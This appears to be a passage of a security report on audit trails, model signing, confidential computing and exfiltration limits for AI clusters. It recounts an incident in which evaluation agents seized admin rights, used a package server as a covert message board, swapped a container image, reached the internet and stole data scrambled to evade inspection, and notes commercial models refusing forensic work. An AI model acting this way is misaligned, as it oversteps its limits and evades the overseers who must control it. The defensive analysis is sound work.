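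A Merkle tree cannot guarantee that entries were true when they arrived, because someone who already controls a machine can send false entries or none. It also cannot stop an administrator from destroying the whole log, although the auditors would notice. For most clusters, a separately administered copy of the log provides most of the benefit. Saving a root hash outside the store every few minutes takes little extra effort and lets auditors detect tampering by the store's own administrator.

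### Signed models and records of origin

On 9 July 2026, agents at OpenAI tricked the package server into storing their own container image under the name of a trusted one. A test machine that later requested the trusted image could have run theirs instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A machine that checked only the name would have accepted the image, but comparing the image's hash with the genuine one's would have exposed the swap. According to noze, Hugging Face checked its own published images and packages this way after its intrusion.

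A signature lets people make the same check without first getting the correct hash from another source. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model, lists the file names and hashes, and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and check the signature. The check fails if even one byte has changed.

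The signer can use a long-lived key or Sigstore, a free service that requires an ordinary login and then issues a certificate valid for a few minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log built on a Merkle tree. A company can search this log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

A provenance record also shows how a file was created. For a checkpoint, it might list the training job, the approved version of the code, the data and the previous checkpoint, all signed by the system that ran the job. If a model later turns out to be corrupted, engineers can follow these records back to the last good checkpoint.

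A valid signature proves only that someone with access to the signing key or account signed these exact files, not that the model is safe, that its training data was clean or that the signer was honest. In LiteLLM's second compromise, on 21 October 2026, the project's own pipeline signed the malicious version. An old model with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so each time the serving machines load a model, they have to check both the signature and a list of permitted versions.

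### The cost of keeping records

A year of audit entries for the hypothetical 8,000-GPU cluster would take up about as much space as two of Reflection AI's pretraining checkpoints, though the usual complaint about audit trails is their volume. This assumes that the cluster's API server handles 500 requests a second and writes one kilobyte about each, which comes to 43 gigabytes a day, or about 16 terabytes a year.

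Storage is therefore a weak objection, but reviewing the entries is a problem. The same server would produce 43 million a day, so if one in a million set off a false alarm, staff would have 43 to investigate daily. Elastic suggests having a language model group related alerts into a single description of a possible attack. Elastic sells such a product, but Hugging Face used the same approach to detect the intrusion into its systems.

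Audit logs can also leak secrets. If the API server records the full response when a program reads a password, everyone with access to the log can read the password. The server should therefore log requests for secrets only at the Metadata level. Passwords are harder to keep out of command logs, because people type them into commands. Hugging Face's log of the July attack referred to stolen credentials, which was one reason the company was glad it had analysed the log on its own machines.

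Staff can reasonably object that a detailed trail shows when they work, how often they make mistakes and which colleagues' files they open. In Germany, a works council has a legal say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. Sites can reduce the intrusion by recording administrative actions instead of every keystroke, and by requiring a reason for each search of one person's history. They should record those searches too. Entries can also have an expiry date. Crosby and Wallach's design lets the log's keeper delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that nothing else was deleted.

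### Alerts and reconstruction in July 2026

Critics also argue that records only explain harm after it happens. In the July 2026 intrusions, both companies had warnings while the agents were still active.

OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on 27 June, when agents scanned the research network for open services. Responders traced the scan to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the server the day before.

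On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had made the server unavailable, another alert led responders to an unauthorised account and signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, but the evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how important the message board was.

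The alert on 19 July was about unusual identity-related requests by the package server's roles. This time OpenAI stopped the evaluations, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before a Hugging Face worker disclosed its credentials, so more logging would not necessarily have helped. The responders knew which evaluation was responsible, but scanning a network is roughly what an agent in a hacking test might be expected to do. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company also estimates, in hindsight, that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, though that alert would have been little use if staff had dismissed it.

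Hugging Face's security tools also raised signals that nobody acted on quickly enough. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* notes that the company's defences spent several days blocking many attempts to make its servers fetch forbidden addresses, and that staff paid no attention. Systems often log blocked attempts as routine information. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the intruders' actions failed, so refusals could have given defenders plenty of warning.

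Accounts differ on what went wrong after that. According to noze, Hugging Face's tools did not connect the signals while the attack was under way. Hugging Face says its AI-assisted system did connect them. Miggo, a security vendor, agrees but adds that the resulting alert had too low a priority to page the on-call team. Hugging Face's response supports Miggo's version, because the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The intruders had spread through its clusters over a weekend, and all three of OpenAI's alerts also came on a Saturday or Sunday.

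The records were more useful after the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 actions, and its replay of the attack groups them into about 6,280 clusters. AI models did the reconstruction in hours, which the company says would usually take days. Commercial models refused to process the attack commands, so the company's investigators ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on their own hardware.

Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own audit trail. According to the summary Schneier quotes, investigators recovered the agents' logs from a machine the agents had taken over elsewhere, then matched them with Hugging Face's platform records. A more careful intruder would have deleted those logs. The total covers only the actions investigators could recover, so the real number may be higher.

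Some evidence in the logs was unreadable because the agents had compressed and scrambled the data they sent out. noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the key. Network records also let Hugging Face rule out bulk copying from an internal database.

Better records of which secrets were read could also have reduced the recovery work. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and began a wider replacement as a precaution. With a complete and trustworthy list of the credentials that intruders read, operators can replace those first and then decide whether to replace the others.

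## Protecting model weights from the administrators of the machines

An audit trail may show that an administrator copied a model, but by then the copy exists. A common objection to access control is that it can't protect a model from the people who run its machines, because someone always has root. The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody must have root on every machine, or nobody could install or repair it.
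2. Root can read everything in a machine's memory.
3. A model's weights must sit unencrypted in some machine's memory while the model runs.
4. Anyone who can read the weights can take them away.

If all four are true, least privilege can only reduce the number of people able to steal the model.

Operators cannot do without root access, but they can give it to fewer people and programs. The weights must also be decrypted for use, because methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models. Operators can still make the weights harder to steal by using confidential computing, which hides part of a machine's memory from root, and by limiting outgoing data, which slows the removal of the weights.

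### Encrypted memory and attestation

In confidential computing, the processor keeps a program's data secret from the machine's operating system and administrators. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor never gives the key to the host, the operating system that runs the physical server, so an administrator with root access to the host can copy the encrypted memory but can't decrypt it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

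NVIDIA extended this protection to its GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined it on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. When the researchers scanned the registers from the host, about 8% of the readings returned a value with the protection off, and 0.02% with it on. The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data they send each other. The weights are not encrypted inside the GPU's memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow (*CloakLM*, 2026), so their secrecy there depends on the firewall.

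Hidden memory is not enough by itself, because root could start a different virtual machine and ask for the weights. The company therefore needs attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the software it has loaded. A typical sequence is:

1. The company encrypts the weights before copying them to the cluster. A key service, run by different administrators on other machines, keeps the key.
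2. A confidential virtual machine starts on a GPU server, and the processor computes a hash of its software, called a measurement.
3. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the new public key and a random number from the key service, which proves that the report is fresh.
4. The GPU signs its own report, with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA fused into the chip. On the H100, this report has 64 measurements of firmware and settings.
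5. The key service checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weight key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Root on the host can intercept the message but can't decrypt it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

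On the graph of reach, this removes the edge from root on a node to the weights, but it adds edges from anyone who can change the list of approved measurements or the approved software. Changes to the list should therefore require two-party authorisation. A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved image includes a remote login for administrators, anyone with that login can read the weights even though the measurement still matches. The measurement also covers only what the machine loads at launch, so the image has to reject unapproved code afterwards.

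Root on the host can still switch the virtual machine off, take its GPU away or delete the encrypted weights. NVIDIA's design is not meant to prevent this. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the accompanying data readable, so root can also follow the commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some. The duration of large transfers also revealed their size. These leaks reveal activity but do not expose the weights.

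### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack made public in October 2025. It uses an interposer, a circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker watch the traffic between them. The targeted servers always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, so the attacker can learn to recognise encrypted values. The researchers extracted the key that signs attestation reports from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign a report for any software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a report from another computer, while their own GPU work ran without protection. Their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier research estimates.

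*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) reduced the cost of parts to $159. Its interposer makes the memory discard chosen writes, so the processor later reads old data that still decrypts correctly. With Intel's default settings, each attempt had a 50% chance of putting a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which let the host read the machine's memory. An attacker who controls the host needs one brief visit to install the interposer and can do the rest in software.

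Operators can't expect a fix soon. Intel (2025) says its technology isn't designed to stop such physical attacks, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a real fix requires new encryption hardware in the processor. An earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted these attacks, but Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow.

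Software-only attacks are a bigger problem for the claim that root can't read the memory, because an administrator may be able to carry them out remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. It requires malicious motherboard firmware, which an administrator may be able to install through the BMC. The firmware interferes with memory traffic so that AMD's security processor reports success without setting up the table that protects virtual machines. The attack, which worked every time, lets the host read protected memory and forge attestation reports.

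AMD released firmware updates, but XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack, published in September, with similar results. It diverts the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret behind the attestation keys on an older generation of AMD server chips, also using only software. Breaking the processor's protection also exposes the GPU, because NVIDIA's design trusts the virtual machine that controls the GPU.

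Another weakness of attestation is that it identifies software but not where the software runs. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a network connection, and that none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. Sakurai proposes that a company sign a certificate for the identification number of each of its processors, so that a key service can refuse all others. The check takes about five milliseconds. It would stop an outsider with a server and an interposer at home, but not a technician in the company's own data centre.

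Confidential computing is still worth having because a stolen root credential is then not enough to copy the weights from memory. The thief also needs an unpatched flaw or physical access to the server. Operators can make either combination less likely by configuring the key service to reject outdated firmware and by not giving root access to people who can open the racks.

### Speed and debugging

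In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without confidential computing on one server with eight B200 GPUs. With it on, well-configured systems answered users' requests 1–3% more slowly. Standard software setups lost 30–40% of their performance, mostly because each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. Bundling the commands for a whole step removed nearly all of that added time.

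Training was 10–13% slower because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted results. On the invented cluster of 8,000 GPUs, that would be like losing 800 to 1,040 of them. The slowdown on a large cluster could be quite different, since Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers.

Harder debugging may be the greater drawback. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling of GPU programs in this mode because a profiler could leak protected data, and it restricts precise timers for a similar reason. Engineers diagnosing a slow or hung job therefore lose some of their best tools. Repair programs that change a job's code, such as ByteDance's, would have to run inside the protected machine and accept only approved code. A sensible compromise is to debug on test models, whose theft would matter little, and use the protected mode for valuable ones.

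### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who can read the weights still has to get them out. The best models are very large, and their users mostly receive text, so operators can cap outgoing traffic at a rate that makes theft slow. The table uses a hypothetical model with 2 terabytes of weights, and the table's last column assumes that the thief first compresses them to a sixteenth of their size.

| Outgoing limit | Time to remove 2 TB | Time after compression |
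|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 40 MB/s | 14 hours | 52 minutes |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 35 hours |

Attackers can compress model weights to steal them faster, which is a serious concern. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) discusses making weights harder to compress, alongside strict upload limits. Defenders can also compress the text they send to users, which allows a lower upload limit. If each user receives 400 bytes of text a second, serving 100,000 users at once requires 40 MB/s. Compressing the text to a tenth of its size reduces this to 4 MB/s, and removing the uncompressed weights then takes nearly six days instead of 14 hours. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests reducing traffic further by having the most capable models send only a few bits to a weaker model, which writes the full answer.

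An intruder who leaks the weights slowly also has to disguise the outgoing data, and could hide pieces of the weights in what appear to be answers to users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore recommends checking that the model produced the answers and allowing only one outgoing message per incoming request.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in time. Agents at OpenAI could run commands on the package server for about nine days before the company took it offline. In nine days at 1 MB/s, a thief could copy out nearly 40% of the hypothetical model's uncompressed weights, or the full compressed weights several times over.

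If the rate at which data can leave the cluster is limited, the accounts that can change the limit need protection. An intruder who raised it from 1 MB/s to 100 Gbit/s could copy the weights out in less than three minutes. The limit should therefore be set in a device that the cluster's administrators can't reconfigure. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, call for a cap enforced by hardware, with transfers too large for the cap leaving on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that the cap might make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres, because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data.

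Limits on outgoing network traffic don't prevent sabotage, because an administrator can delete checkpoints or change a system prompt without sending anything out. They also don't stop a technician from walking out with a disk, though encryption makes its data unreadable without the key.

### RAND's security levels and current practice

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out the most widely used scale for this kind of protection. Each of the scale's five levels is defined by the attackers a company could probably stop.

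| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues identify 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. They recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and using confidential computing. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* advises companies to limit access by role, encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and keep them on secure servers instead of local devices.

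In their draft standard for SL5, the top security level, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Their design puts the weights in isolated enclaves that run only approved, signed code, on a network with no outside connections. They judge that current hardware falls short, partly because the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the server's CPU. They aim to make SL5 achievable for AI companies by 2028 or 2029.

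In 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its ASL-3 standard, which is on a separate scale from RAND's similarly named SL3. The controls include "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. If unusual traffic suggests that someone is removing weights, the company's systems can block it. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would struggle to remove the weights before being detected. It also found that to set the limits, it had to learn what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

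Those measures target attackers who do not work for a state. Even so, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company had promised too much, because its policy covered corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The objection is a good one wherever a cloud provider's staff have root on the servers or can open the racks, because the customer's permissions do not restrict them. Confidential computing would help against staff with root, but much less against staff with physical access to the machines.

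### Ideas that fit in a conversation

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, examines how to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. These insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Weights are large files, but some insights take only a few sentences to explain, and a 10-kilobyte description would pass a 1 MB/s limit in a hundredth of a second.

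A stolen insight, such as a better training method, can be worth more than stolen weights because it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while the weights provide only one working model. Using the insight requires computing power and skilled engineers, so insights are most valuable to rival companies and states.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain insights and define five insight security levels. The 20 experts they consulted considered human weaknesses, such as careless conversations, highly exploitable by every class of attacker. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information, people and systems so that few individuals know a complete method. This affects even administrators who never work with GPUs, because someone who runs the company's chat system or code repository may be able to read more of its insights than any single researcher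 can.

The lower security levels mostly require good ordinary security. The top two may require isolated buildings, intensive background checks, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Some of these measures are possible only with government help. Researchers who can't freely discuss each other's work will probably progress more slowly, which could reduce a company's lead more than a leak would.
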